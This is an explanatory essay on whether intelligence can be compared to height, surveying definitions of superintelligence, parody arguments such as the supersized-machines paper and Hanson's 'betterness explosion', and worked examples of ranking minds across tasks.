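# Is Intelligence Like Height? How to Judge the Comparison in Arguments About Superintelligence

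## The comparison with height and what it is meant to settle

A superintelligence is a possible future intellect, most likely a machine, that would greatly outperform humans in nearly every cognitive domain. Some researchers expect AI companies to build one and fear the result. Others doubt that the idea is coherent, partly because they deny that one being can simply have more intelligence than another. Both camps compare intelligence with physical traits to make their case, and the critics' preferred comparison is with height.

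Tom Griffiths, who works on psychology and computer science at Princeton, compared intelligence with height in the Guardian on 3 May 2026. Marks on a doorframe are enough to record a child's growth because height is a single number. Griffiths wrote that "there is only one way to be tall" but many ways to be smart, and concluded that AI will be better than people in some ways and worse in others.

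That conclusion contains a forecast that does not follow from the contrast alone. If intelligence consists of ten separate abilities, a machine might be better than people at six and worse at four, or it might be better at all ten. Both results are consistent with there being ten abilities, so anyone who expects the mixed one needs a further reason.

*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces the character of human thought to three limits: people have little time to learn, only one brain each to compute with, and no way to copy the contents of that brain into another. Machines largely escape these limits. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had more than 400 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of training data, roughly what a person would produce by talking without a break for 5,000 years. People have to manage with far less, so they become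 good at learning from a few examples, breaking problems into parts and teaching one another. A machine without these limits may never develop those habits. For the Rubik's cube, for example, researchers have computed the shortest solution from every starting position, which never takes more than 20 moves, and stored the solutions in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers need about 50 moves, but their methods fit into a short booklet.

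This is a good reason to expect machines to solve problems differently from people, but a weaker reason to expect them to stay worse at something. The table beats the booklet on the number of moves, and Griffiths allowed that machines may become superhuman while a distinctively human "flavor" of intelligence survives. In fields with very little data, such as particle physics, engineers also have a motive to build machines that learn from few examples as people do.

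### Superintelligence as a list and as a line

The idea of superintelligence is older than the word. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965), a statistician and colleague of Alan Turing, held that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. He defined it as one that would greatly outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, a definition that the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) quote in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*.

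The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined superintelligence several times. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) defined it as an intellect far superior to even the most gifted people in "practically every field", and his examples ranged from social skills to wisdom and creativity in science. In a short essay called *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) referred to "every significant cognitive domain" and described intelligence as a "panoply of cognitive capacities". His 2014 book, also called *Superintelligence*, contains the definition now in general use, an intellect whose cognitive performance is far above the human level in "virtually all domains of interest".

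All these definitions compare abilities domain by domain, and none requires combining the domains into a total. In 1998 Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community from superintelligence, although they can do things that no individual can. He did so partly because they do much worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community. So on this definition, being far better in one field does not make up for a gap in another. The phrase "of interest" still leaves someone to decide which domains count.

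Bostrom has also drawn a picture that assumes much more. In a TED talk excerpted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, AI starts at zero intelligence and, after years of hard work, reaches the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a "village idiot". Moments later it passes Ed Witten, a celebrated physicist. This picture places mice, chimpanzees and people on a single line. The distances matter as well as the order, because Bostrom's point is that the dullest and most brilliant humans are close together.

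Someone could reject this line and keep the definition, though critics do not always notice this. In an interview with Arnold (2026), *There Is No Scale of Intelligence*, the philosopher Tim Crane denied that any single scale could rank people, machines and animals, and concluded that there is no such thing as Bostrom's superintelligence. For Crane, "intelligent" is a term of evaluation, like "moral". We apply it to a performance in its context, and no hidden quantity lies behind the judgement. He may well be right about the word, but a machine that outdid people at science, strategy, persuasion and so on, each judged on its own terms, would still meet Bostrom's 2014 definition.

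The single-scale view is that one can place minds, at least roughly, on one line from less to more intelligent. The many-dimensions view is that intelligence is a set of separate abilities with no one right way of adding them up. Chilson and Schwitzgebel hold the many-dimensions view. They argue that any formula that reduces a mind's abilities to one score has a rival that is about as plausible and gives a very different score.

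### Narrow and general

A narrow capacity is an ability or trait limited to one kind of thing, such as height, running speed or skill at chess. General intelligence is the ability to do well, or learn to do well, across a wide range of tasks. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, had only a narrow capacity. Chilson and Schwitzgebel write that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall, and a self-driving car with a chessboard in front of its camera could not submit a valid move.

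The dispute is partly about how wide the range must be. Humans succeed only in rather special surroundings. Most human plans would fail quickly in the deep sea or in interstellar space, and no human can detect electrical fields in water. Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) still usually take the human range as the standard. A Google DeepMind statement that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote describes AGI as AI at least as capable as humans "at most cognitive tasks". This is a much weaker requirement than Bostrom's "virtually all", and two people who disagree about whether a given system is generally intelligent may disagree only about whether to require "most" or "virtually all".

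Transfer is improvement on one task caused by learning or training on another. For example, someone who knows Spanish learns Italian faster. Deep Blue's skill at chess, by contrast, did not help it do anything else. If learning one thing helps with many others, transfer is one way general intelligence could be more than a bundle of narrow capacities.

In a common story, AI advances from narrow systems to human-level general intelligence and then to superintelligence. Unlike a ranking by height, this one changes measure partway, from breadth of ability to level of performance. Narrow AI ranks below people because it can do so few things, even if it beats them at its own task, while superintelligence ranks above them because it does nearly everything better.

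### What height has that intelligence may lack

Height has at least six properties that an argument about intelligence may borrow or deny.

- It is one attribute. Two people of the same height may have legs and trunks of different lengths, but these are lengths along the same line, so they add up without dispute.
- It orders everyone. Of any two people, one is taller or they are equally tall, and nobody has to ask "taller at what?"
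- It has a unit and a zero. A centimetre is the same difference everywhere, and an adult of 180 centimetres is exactly twice as tall as a child of 90. A measure of this kind is a ratio scale.
- It has no ceiling in principle. Biology limits how tall people grow, but no number of metres is the last one.
- It does not increase itself. Nobody grows by making good use of the height they already have.
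- It confers little else. Tall people reach high shelves and have an edge at basketball, but extra height does not bring mathematical skill or a talent for persuasion.

A quantity can have some of height's properties without the others, as several of the comparisons in Togelius (2023), *Analogies for thinking about intelligence as a quantity*, show. Volume has an order, a unit and no ceiling, but it is the product of separate dimensions rather than a single attribute like height. Colour has components that vary independently, and each has a maximum in any given colour scheme. Speed is a single number but needs a direction, and a traveller who heads north cannot also be heading south. If intelligence were like that, a gain in one ability could rule out a gain in another. Funniness has a rough order, since most people agree that some people are funnier than others, though tastes differ between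 cultures. But it is hard to imagine a joke that scores 100 on a scale where the funniest joke anybody has heard scores 10.

Togelius concluded that there is no reason to believe that intelligence is like mass or energy, an unbounded quantity that means the same for every organism and machine. Togelius gives no way to decide which of the other analogies is best, and acknowledges that this would take a better definition of intelligence than anyone has. Readers can assess a given argument without choosing an analogy, by taking the properties one at a time and asking which of them the argument uses.

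Listing the properties separately also shows that a difference from height can support either side. If intelligence is several attributes, or fails to put every pair of minds in order, then "smarter than humans" becomes unclear, as critics say. *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, by Towell, discusses a remark by the AI researcher François Chollet, who denies that intelligence is unbounded as height is. Differences in the last two properties on the list instead support worry about superintelligence. Good thought that machine intelligence could increase itself, since designing machines is an intellectual activity. Bostrom credited humanity's dominant position on Earth to its brains rather than its muscles or teeth, in effect claiming that intelligence confers a great deal else. Someone might therefore agree with Griffiths that intelligence is very unlike height and be more worried about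 AI for that reason.

### How each side uses the comparison

The technology writer Kevin Kelly made the boldest version of the critics' case in an essay on his website, The Technium. He argued that because intelligence has more than one dimension, it means nothing to call a machine "smarter than humans". Griffiths's point about height supports the same premise but leads to a milder conclusion, since a machine that is better in some ways and worse in others can still be compared with people, one ability at a time.

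Defenders reply with other physical comparisons. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* approvingly quotes a parody about machines larger than people, but baseball provides a plainer example. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, used it to answer Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Playing centre field takes many skills, including running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every professional in the major leagues is a far better centre fielder than Felten because each is far better at all of these skills. One individual can therefore exceed another in a trait that has many parts.

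Felten left open whether machine intelligence has many dimensions and rejected only Kelly's inference from them. The example supports that narrow point, because "better" has a clear meaning whenever one party leads on every component. One reader of the post objected that people know pretty well what the component skills of centre field are, and asked whether anyone has as good a grip on the components of intelligence. The objection is fair, since without an agreed list nobody can check that a machine leads on every component. The example also gives no reason to think that machines will reach that point. Felten's post predicts a long period in which machines lead on some aspects of intelligence and people on others, with machines overtaking gradually.

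Some of the people most alarmed about AI accept Kelly's premise that intelligence has many dimensions. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No". It adds that animal intelligence is not a simple quantity either, yet humans far outstrip chimpanzees. So a critic who shows that intelligence has many dimensions has not yet addressed the point in dispute.

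### Questions to put to an argument

Anyone who meets the comparison, from either camp, can ask the following.

1. What does the author want the comparison to show, and would the same reasoning prove that no machine can be larger than a person? Such machines exist, so reasoning that rules them out must be faulty somewhere.
2. Can one mind rank above another when they have different strengths? A lead on every ability is the easy case. A lead on most of them requires some judgement about which abilities count for more.
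3. Does ability in one domain carry over to others? If it does not, progress at mathematics or programming says little about progress at diplomacy.
4. What do test scores show? People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but it takes a separate argument to read the same pattern in the same way when it turns up among machines.
5. Do differences in intelligence have units? "Smarter" needs only an order. "Twice as smart" needs a unit and a zero, and even the claim that the village idiot stands close to Witten needs some way to compare distances.
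6. Is there a ceiling, and can intelligence increase itself? A ceiling just above the human level would cut self-improvement short, while a very high one would not by itself set self-improvement going.
7. What does the argument for catastrophic risk need? Perhaps it needs a machine that surpasses people at everything, or perhaps only one that surpasses them at the abilities that bring power, whatever it does badly besides.

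## Testing an argument by replacing intelligence with size

One way to test an argument about superintelligence is to replace intelligence with another trait and see whether the conclusion becomes absurd. For example, we can ask whether the same reasoning would prove that no machine can be larger than a person. This old technique produces a parody argument, which copies another argument's form on a different subject to show that the form is faulty.

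In *Logical Analogies*, the philosopher Trudy Govier (1985) describes an exchange about marijuana. Norman Podhoretz had argued that marijuana leads to heroin in many cases, because nearly all heroin addicts had begun by smoking marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger replied that nearly all heroin addicts had begun by drinking water, so water must be a dangerous drug too.

### What an absurd conclusion proves

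Heidelberger's parody has a true premise and a false conclusion. Lander University's logic notes explain that no valid argument can have both, and that if one argument is invalid because of its form, every other argument of that form is invalid too. Podhoretz's statistic therefore cannot establish by itself that marijuana is dangerous.

Marijuana may still be dangerous. Podhoretz could have added that people who smoke it are more likely to take up heroin than similar people who do not. Nobody can make that comparison for water, because everyone drinks it. Checking the added premise requires evidence about marijuana users, which the parody does not provide.

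Suppose a critic argues from a premise P about intelligence to a conclusion C. If P is true of size but C is false of size, then P alone does not entail C. The critic can add a premise Q so that P and Q together entail C. Q must be false of size, since otherwise C would be true of size too. But Q may be true of intelligence, and only evidence about intelligence can settle whether it is.

A parody with a false premise works differently, because a valid argument can lead from a false premise to an absurd conclusion. The best-known case is Gaunilo's parody of Anselm's argument for the existence of God. Anselm argued that God is the greatest conceivable thing, and that such a thing must exist because it would otherwise be less great. Gaunilo used the same steps to argue that a perfect island exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontological Arguments*, the two arguments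 are either both valid or both invalid. Anyone who accepts Anselm's argument and rejects Gaunilo's must therefore find a premise that is true of God and false of the island.

The philosopher Alvin Plantinga proposed a difference between God and islands. He argued that knowledge has a maximum, knowing everything, but that there is no greatest possible island because another palm tree would always improve it. The encyclopedia's objection is that palm trees eventually overcrowd an island. Even if Plantinga is wrong about palm trees, his is the right kind of reply to a parody because it identifies the premise that differs and gives a reason. Just saying that God is unlike an island, or that intelligence is unlike size, is not enough.

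Many arguments about AI claim only that something is likely. Govier thinks parodies can refute such arguments too, and counts Podhoretz's among them. But Pima Open's *Analogical Reasoning* points out that content matters more than form in these cases. A parody of a forecast works only to the extent that the two subjects are similar in whatever made the forecast seem likely.

### Seven arguments against very large machines

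The parody that AGI Friday quotes comes from *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), an April Fools' Day paper that claims to prove that no machine will ever exceed human size. Its nine authors include the physicist Max Tegmark and three researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed at Oxford. They stay in character and never name their targets, but most are easy to recognise.

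| Argument about size | Argument about AI that it copies | Does the parody defeat it? | Premise that would rescue it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nobody fully understands how a human body grows, so nobody can build anything larger. | Nobody fully understands the brain, so nobody can build a machine that outthinks it. | Yes. Shipbuilders do not need developmental biology. | Engineers can produce intelligence only by first understanding how brains do it. |
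| 2. Size has countless measures, so "human-level largeness" means nothing. | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. | Yes, as it stands. | No machine can lead on every ability that matters, and there is no reasonable way to weigh leads against lags. |
| 3. People can climb on one another's shoulders without limit, so no machine is larger than a human. | Humans are already universal thinkers, so no machine can outthink them. | Yes. Two things can both be extendable while one is far ahead. | Differences in speed and memory never matter. |
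| 4. Evolution taught people to fear large beings, so belief in large machines is false. | Fear of AI comes from instinct or macho culture, so it is mistaken. | Yes. The origin of a belief does not settle its truth. | The belief has no other support. Even then it would be unsupported, which is weaker than false. |
| 5. A human and a machine together are larger than the machine alone, so larger-than-human machines make no sense. | Human-machine teams will always beat machines alone, so no machine will be superhuman. | Yes. A machine can beat a person and still lose to a team. | "Superhuman" means better than every team that includes a human, and people always add something. |
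| 6. No machine can be "larger than life", so none is truly large. | No machine is conscious or truly understands, so none is truly intelligent. | In part. Machines may lack consciousness and still outperform people. | The abilities at issue require consciousness. |
| 7. Quantum mechanics and Gödel's theorem rule out large machines. | Quantum effects or Gödel's theorem show that minds can do what no computer can. | No. The parody has no steps to compare with the original's. | People reliably see truths that no program can reach, and superhuman performance depends on this. |

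The argument about teams is weaker for intelligence than for size, because the AI version has a doubtful premise as well as a bad inference. A sailor and a ship together are always larger than the ship because sizes add up, but abilities may not. A weak chess player who keeps overruling a strong chess program makes the team worse than the program alone.

The argument about being "larger than life" is a poor test because it depends on a pun. Govier gives a similar example of two arguments with matching wording. One is that Joe is famous and anyone famous is rich, so Joe is rich. The other is that Sherlock Holmes is fictional and anyone fictional is real, so Holmes is real. Govier denies that they are logically parallel, because "fictional" and "real" do not describe people in the way that "famous" and "rich" do. The "larger than life" argument is likewise not parallel to a philosopher's doubt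 that machines understand anything, because that doubt does not depend on two senses of a word.

A sequel, *On the Impossibility of Superintelligent Rubik's Cube Solvers* (Gwern, 2024), uses a better substitute for this purpose, replacing intelligence with cube-solving instead of size. Gwern had the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the 23,000-word essay. Its targets include John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment meant to show that a program can handle symbols correctly without understanding them. Even if no machine understands the cube, the lookup table of shortest solutions needs far fewer moves than any human champion, so Searle could be right about understanding without giving anyone a reason to expect the human to do better. Cube-solving would be a bad substitute in the argument about measures, though, because everyone can agree on what counts as solving a cube quickly.

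Gödel's first incompleteness theorem states, roughly, that any consistent formal system able to express enough arithmetic contains statements it can neither prove nor refute. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued from this result that human minds are not computers, since mathematicians can see that some of these statements are true. Garfinkel and colleagues instead present equations from quantum stochastic calculus and some exotic set theory, then say that the remaining details are too dense for a general audience. This is a good joke about a kind of bad paper, but it does not address Lucas and Penrose's argument. Refuting that argument requires asking, for example, how mathematicians could know that their own reasoning is consistent.

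### Does "human-level" mean anything?

The second of the seven arguments matters most here because people still seriously make the same argument about intelligence. Kelly, for example, claims that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. Garfinkel and colleagues ask whether a machine reaches human-level largeness when it matches the average person's height, or volume, or weight, or perhaps "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". They note that people vary greatly on all these measures, and that no single measure is accepted even for comparing humans. They conclude that any future machine will surely be "larger than humans on some metrics and smaller than humans on others". Griffiths's 2026 forecast about AI has nearly the same wording, although Griffiths also gives reasons that do not come from the comparison with height.

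Stripped down, the argument runs as follows:

1. A trait has many measures, and none of them is the right one.
2. Therefore "more of the trait than a human has" has no clear meaning.

The premise is true of size, but the conclusion is false, because having many measures does not make a comparison meaningless when they all rank the things the same way. A city bus is larger than a person, and nobody needs to ask which measure the speaker had in mind. Even the silly formula gives about 56,000 for a person 170 centimetres tall with a girth of 90 centimetres, and about 312,000 for a bus 3 metres high and 29 metres around. The bus is greater in both height and girth, so it also scores higher on any formula that goes up when either of them does.

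Measures of size do not always agree. In a footnote, Garfinkel and colleagues admit that some existing machines exceed human size "in narrow dimensions", and give lamp-posts as the example. A lamp-post is taller than a person but also thinner. The critics are right that whether a lamp-post is larger depends on the measure, and that it is a mistake to insist on a yes or no without choosing one.

The parody defeats the claim that many measures always make "more than human" meaningless, but it does not settle whether they do so for a particular machine. Deep Blue was like a lamp-post, far above people at chess and far below them at nearly everything else. A superintelligence in Bostrom's sense would be like a bus, far above people on nearly every measure. Critics who say no such machine is possible need a premise that does not hold for buses. They could argue that some human ability is beyond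 any machine, or that getting better at one ability makes a system worse at another. Either premise would be enough if true, but would need its own evidence.

Critics can also repeat a reader's objection to Felten's baseball example, that there is no agreed list of the components of intelligence. Qualia Computing's *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2016) describes intelligence as a "folk concept", so any precise definition merely stipulates a meaning. It contrasts the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, popular among researchers who study mental tests, with Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences, which includes musical, interpersonal and existential intelligence. A machine could lead on everything in the first theory and do badly on Gardner's list.

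Intelligence does differ from size in this way, but that does not show that the machine will lag on some ability. If a machine led on both lists, the comparison would come out the same whichever list we used.

Defenders also argue that a vague word can be good enough. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) claims that arguments about an intelligence explosion need intelligence to exist only "in the normal fuzzy way that all concepts exist". Theories of Intelligence, a Substack newsletter, reports a comparison with flight from a talk on AI progress. Between 1903 and 1905 the Wright brothers went from flying tens of feet to hundreds and then much further, and onlookers could see the improvement without a precise definition of flying. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a definition before admitting any progress. But distance and time in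 the air improved together, so either would have served as a measure. A vague word is a bigger problem when a system improves at one thing and stalls at another.

### Is size the right substitute?

Togelius finds the jokes in the supersized-machines paper clever but thinks they "rely on the idea that intelligence and mass are the same sort of thing". Mass has a simple definition, but despite repeated attempts, nobody has found one for intelligence that also fits how people use the word.

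This does not answer the argument about measures. Garfinkel and colleagues deliberately chose largeness, which covers height, volume, weight and more, and has no single definition. The parody would not have worked with mass, which does have one. The two subjects of a parody also don't have to be the same sort of thing, and Heidelberger did not think that marijuana was a sort of water. They only need to share the feature from which the original argument draws its conclusion.

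Togelius's objection is much stronger against anyone who reads the paper as evidence that superintelligence is possible. People know that machines can be larger than humans because they have seen ships and buses, and because nothing about size sets a limit near that of the human body. Whether intelligence has a limit, and where, is a separate question, and the answer depends on which of the alternatives Togelius considers is right.

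| If intelligence is like... | Can one mind rank above another? | Is there a limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | Always, on one scale that fits every mind. | No. |
| Computing speed | Easily between machines of the same type. Between types, the same number of instructions per second can mean different things. | Probably, because of the physics of each machine. |
| Velocity | In speed, yes, but two fast minds may be heading in different directions. | None that the comparison supplies, though progress one way may prevent progress another way. |
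| Colour | Only when one colour is at least as strong in every component. | Yes, a maximum for each component. |
| Volume | Always, by multiplying the dimensions, so a long thin box can outrank a cube. | No. |
| Funniness | Roughly, and differently for different audiences. | Probably. |

The colours teal and maroon, mentioned by Togelius, make a good test case. On a computer screen, teal mixes green and blue, while maroon is a dark red, so neither has more of all three primary colours than the other. White has more red, green and blue than either. White is therefore clearly "more than teal", but it is unclear whether maroon is.

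Each of these comparisons allows at least some minds to rank above others, so none of them makes "smarter than humans" meaningless. They differ much more over whether intelligence has a limit. If intelligence is like colour or funniness, a machine may surpass people and then reach a maximum, whereas if it is like volume, the machine could keep improving. Togelius's list is therefore a stronger objection to unlimited self-improvement than to superintelligence. But a maximum is little comfort unless it is close to the human level.

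### Replacing intelligence with "betterness"

Sceptics of superintelligence also use parodies. One parodies Good's argument that machine intelligence could increase itself because an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes this passage at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

The economist Robin Hanson (2011) replaces intelligence with "betterness" in *The Betterness Explosion*. Suppose someone discovers a good general theory of how to make things better. They first use it to improve their own health, wealth and work ethic, which helps them improve the theory. After a few rounds they can build better businesses, win elections or design better weapons, and before long they rule the world. So it would seem very important that the first person to discover the theory be nice.

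Hanson thinks this is silly because there is little reason to expect any such theory. He thinks "intelligence", as believers in an explosion use the word, means little more than mental betterness. An intelligent thing has many useful abilities, and there is usually no quick way to improve them all unless something has been holding them all back. For example, a drugged person who can hardly think may improve at almost everything when the drug wears off. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he takes a similar view of insects, whose intelligence lies largely in doing many small things robustly in complicated surroundings.

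Hanson's earlier post *Is The City-ularity Near?* (2010) uses cities to make the same point. One estimate valued land in the New York area at $28 trillion in 2006, and most of that value comes from how the city brings people together. A planner with a deep mathematical theory of cities might design a far better city, earn trillions from it and spend them on a war machine. Nobody worries about this, because cities work well by getting many details right. Hanson expects minds to improve gradually for the same reason.

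The parody about size reaches a false conclusion from a true premise, that size has many measures, whereas Hanson's starts from a premise that hardly anybody believes, that a powerful theory of betterness exists. If such a theory existed, its discoverer might become very powerful, so Hanson's parody does not show that Good's reasoning is invalid. It does draw attention to a premise that an explosion may need, that some improvement would raise many mental abilities at once, including the ability to find the next improvement. Hanson draws the suitably modest conclusion that an explosion is possible, but that people should want clearer signs that a powerful theory of intelligence exists before they worry much about one.

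Readers of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, objected to this part of the comparison. One argued that a better cup of tea and a better car share no mechanism, whereas a single mechanism might well support all kinds of intelligent behaviour. This reader quotes Hanson as replying that theories of betterness can exist but "are unlikely to add great power". The reader identifies the right premise, a shared mechanism, but only asserts that intelligence may have one.

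Another reader made a stronger objection, that an intelligence explosion does not require any theory. Engineers could add some neurons to a mind in software, see whether it runs mazes better, and keep the change if it does. Evolution needed tens of thousands of years for this kind of trial and error, but engineers working in software would not need that long. If that is right, the lack of a grand theory would not prevent an explosion, and the dispute is about how quickly such tinkering produces improvements.

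Hanson thinks "smarter" has a meaning. In a later passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, he defines it as "better able to do a wide range of mental tasks given fixed resources". But he doubts that one small team's AI could, within days to months, become so much smarter than everything else that it outgrows the rest of the world economy. Someone can therefore reject Kelly's claim about meaning and still find the explosion unlikely.

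### How to judge a parody

1. Write out the original argument and put the parody beside it, line by line. If the lines do not match, as with the jokes about Gödel, the parody does not test the argument.
2. Check whether the parody's premises are true and its conclusion false. If they are, the original argument is invalid or leaves something out. If one of the premises is doubtful, as with the theory of betterness, examine the matching premise about intelligence.
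3. Work out what premise would repair the original argument. It has to be one that fails for the substitute.
4. Look for evidence on that premise in what is known about minds and machines. Facts about buses or cities will not supply it.

A parody with sound logic can still mislead, most often because readers take the failure of an argument against superintelligence as an argument for it. The existence of buses refutes a bad proof that no machine can surpass people in intelligence, but it does not make such a machine any more likely.

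Parodies also tend to target the most extreme version of a view. In a footnote, Garfinkel and colleagues explain why they argue that supersized machines are impossible rather than just unlikely to arrive soon. Many academics who worry about such machines, they write, accept that the machines are unlikely soon but want to prepare anyway, just as people wear seatbelts. The joke is fair against sceptics who think a low probability ends the discussion. But none of the seven arguments represents sceptics who think that superintelligence is a century away and that early preparation would be wasted.

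Some substitutions are so easy to make that they show little about the word being replaced. The post *The Futility of Intelligence* replaces "superhuman intelligence" with "superhuman magic" in a sentence about a machine that uses the internet to gain physical manipulators, and asks whether the new sentence conveys any less. This is a fair criticism of people who use "intelligence" as a complete explanation of how a machine would do something. But it doesn't show that intelligence isn't a real ability, because "magic" could also replace "engineering" in many sentences about bridges, and engineering is a real skill.

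The word substituted for "intelligence" can also decide the result in advance. Superintelligence looks obviously possible when the substitute is "size", and an intelligence explosion looks ridiculous when it is "betterness". Yudkowsky calls a similar problem in forecasting "reference class tennis". One person compares self-improving AI to the invention of agriculture, another compares it to the panic over the end of the Mayan calendar in 2012, and each thinks the comparison settles the question. Yudkowsky would rather model what causes growth in each case and ask which of those causes would be present in AI.

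## Deciding whether one mind can be ranked above another

A critic can agree that a bus is larger than a person and still doubt that minds can be compared in the same way. The bus is larger by nearly every measure of size, but one mind is often stronger than another in some abilities and weaker in others. Animals are the most familiar examples.

### The case against ranking minds

In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly lists eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus, a squirrel and a gorilla. If intelligence were a single dimension, there would be a correct order for them, but Kelly says science has no evidence of one. He also says, without giving a source, that a squirrel can remember for years where it left several thousand acorns. No person could do the same, so squirrels exceed us in one type of cognition while being dim in others.

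Part of this argument is weak. Kelly notes that we have no single measure of animal intelligence, but some days were hotter than others before anyone had a thermometer. Kelly also says that cockroaches and bacteria are as highly evolved as humans, since every living species comes from an equally long line of survivors, but the length of that line is not a measure of how well bacteria plan or remember. The squirrel is better evidence, because it leads on one ability and trails on others.

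A blogger at The New Atlantis supports Kelly with more examples. He writes that dogs read human gestures and tones of voice in ways that chimpanzees cannot, but cannot use tools as crows do. Whether dogs, chimpanzees or crows are more intelligent is, in his words, "not really a meaningful question". He also dislikes such rankings because eugenicists used them to grade people's worth, though he grants that ranking ability does not logically imply ranking worth.

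The computer scientist Ernest Davis made a more specific objection in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, his review of Bostrom's book (Davis, 2014; published in *Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). Bostrom's differential equations for the growth of intelligence treat it as a quantity with one value at any moment. Davis expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but he thought that without it there was much less reason to expect intelligence to pass quickly from human to superhuman. Processing speed, memory and brain size do have single values, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence across species, since "we have no useful measure or even definition of intelligence across animals".

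*Davis on AI capability and motivation*, a reply published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, points out that Bostrom offered the equations only as illustrations and said that a profile of many abilities could replace the single value. The philosopher David Chalmers had already put the argument in terms of programming ability and various "specific reasoning abilities", without mentioning intelligence. This is a good answer to the charge that the argument needs a single scale, but a weaker answer to Davis's doubt about speed, because if several abilities have to improve together, one that stalls may hold up the rest.

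Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain in more detail why any total score would be arbitrary. Someone who wants a total must divide cognition into types of task, decide how much each type matters, measure a system on all of them and choose a formula for combining the results. The formula might keep the total low for any system that is hopeless at something important. If one model built this way gives a system an intelligence score of 3.56, another model that is about as plausible will give it a very different score. Using human abilities as the standard does not solve the problem, because it favours whatever our species happens to be good at. Apes, they point out, are bad at spelling but presumably have general intelligence too.

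They expect comparison to be especially hard with AI, which they call "strange intelligence". We find a dog's mind more familiar than an octopus's, and AI is stranger than either because it shares neither our evolution nor our bodily needs. A strange intelligence may combine superhuman insight with bizarre mistakes, even within one domain. For example, a program may identify most pictures correctly and then mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. They think one such mistake does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that people lack it. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test does not show that a system has general intelligence.

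### Three different claims

People who object to ranking minds often run together three claims.

1. There is no complete ranking. For at least some pairs of minds, neither ranks above the other, and they are not equal either.
2. There is no ranking at all. No mind ranks above any other.
3. No system will exceed humans at everything.

Kelly's animal examples support only the claim that the ranking is incomplete, meaning that some pairs of animals can't be ranked. Someone who can't say whether a parrot is cleverer than an octopus may still be sure that the parrot is cleverer than a clam. Yet Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, which would follow if there were no ranking at all. Later he also predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better".

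The academic critics are more careful, rejecting a single scale but not every comparison. Davis calls it "true and important" that Einstein and the village idiot differ very little compared with a man and a mouse, so he evidently thinks some minds rank above others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel concede that chess machines are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness".

An incomplete ranking implies neither of the other claims. Suppose, for example, that a person and two AI systems take tests on four tasks.

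| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average with equal weights | Average with weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| System A | 95 | 90 | 40 | 30 | 63.75 | 51.5 |
| System B | 90 | 85 | 70 | 65 | 77.5 | 73 |

With equal weights, A beats the person by 63.75 to 60. Someone who cares more about the later tasks might choose the second set of weights, which gives A a score of 9.5 + 18 + 12 + 12 = 51.5, so A loses. Unless there is a reason to prefer one set of weights, A and the person have no definite order.

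B beats the person under any set of weights, because its lowest score is 65 and a weighted average can't be lower than the lowest score in it. B dominates the person, meaning it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. So in this example some pairs can be ranked, though not all, and B is better than the person at every task.

### How much the weights matter

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's point about Model X and Model Y therefore holds for A but only partly for B. Two models can give B quite different scores, such as 77.5 and 73, and still both rank it above the person.

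When neither side dominates, it helps to ask how lopsided the weights would have to be to reverse a ranking. Suppose that Tasks 1 and 2 have the same weight as each other, and so do Tasks 3 and 4. A then beats the person whenever the first pair carries more than about 43% of the total weight, so reasonable people could easily disagree about which ranks higher. A and B also have no strict order, since A is five points ahead on each of the first two tasks and neither dominates the other. But A beats B overall only if those two tasks carry more than about 87% of the weight, so almost everyone choosing weights would put B first.

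Weighted averages also assume that, before weighting, ten points on one task are worth as much as ten points on another. Dominance does not need this assumption because it only requires knowing who is ahead on each task.

The ranking also depends on the formula for combining scores. The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, and a low score reduces it more than it reduces an ordinary average. A's geometric mean is 56.6, so A now ranks below the person, although all four tasks still count equally. B still ranks above the person, because a geometric mean cannot fall below the lowest score either.

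The same is true of real scores. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides general intelligence into ten abilities, including reasoning, working memory and speed, and gives each a weight of 10%. A well-educated adult would score 100%. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Newer models have since replaced both.

GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, and Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that high scores on other abilities should make up for this. A system with 90% for processing speed and zero for memory storage would still get nine points from the two combined. Reynolds asks whether a system that cannot retain new information from one session to the next is generally intelligent at all.

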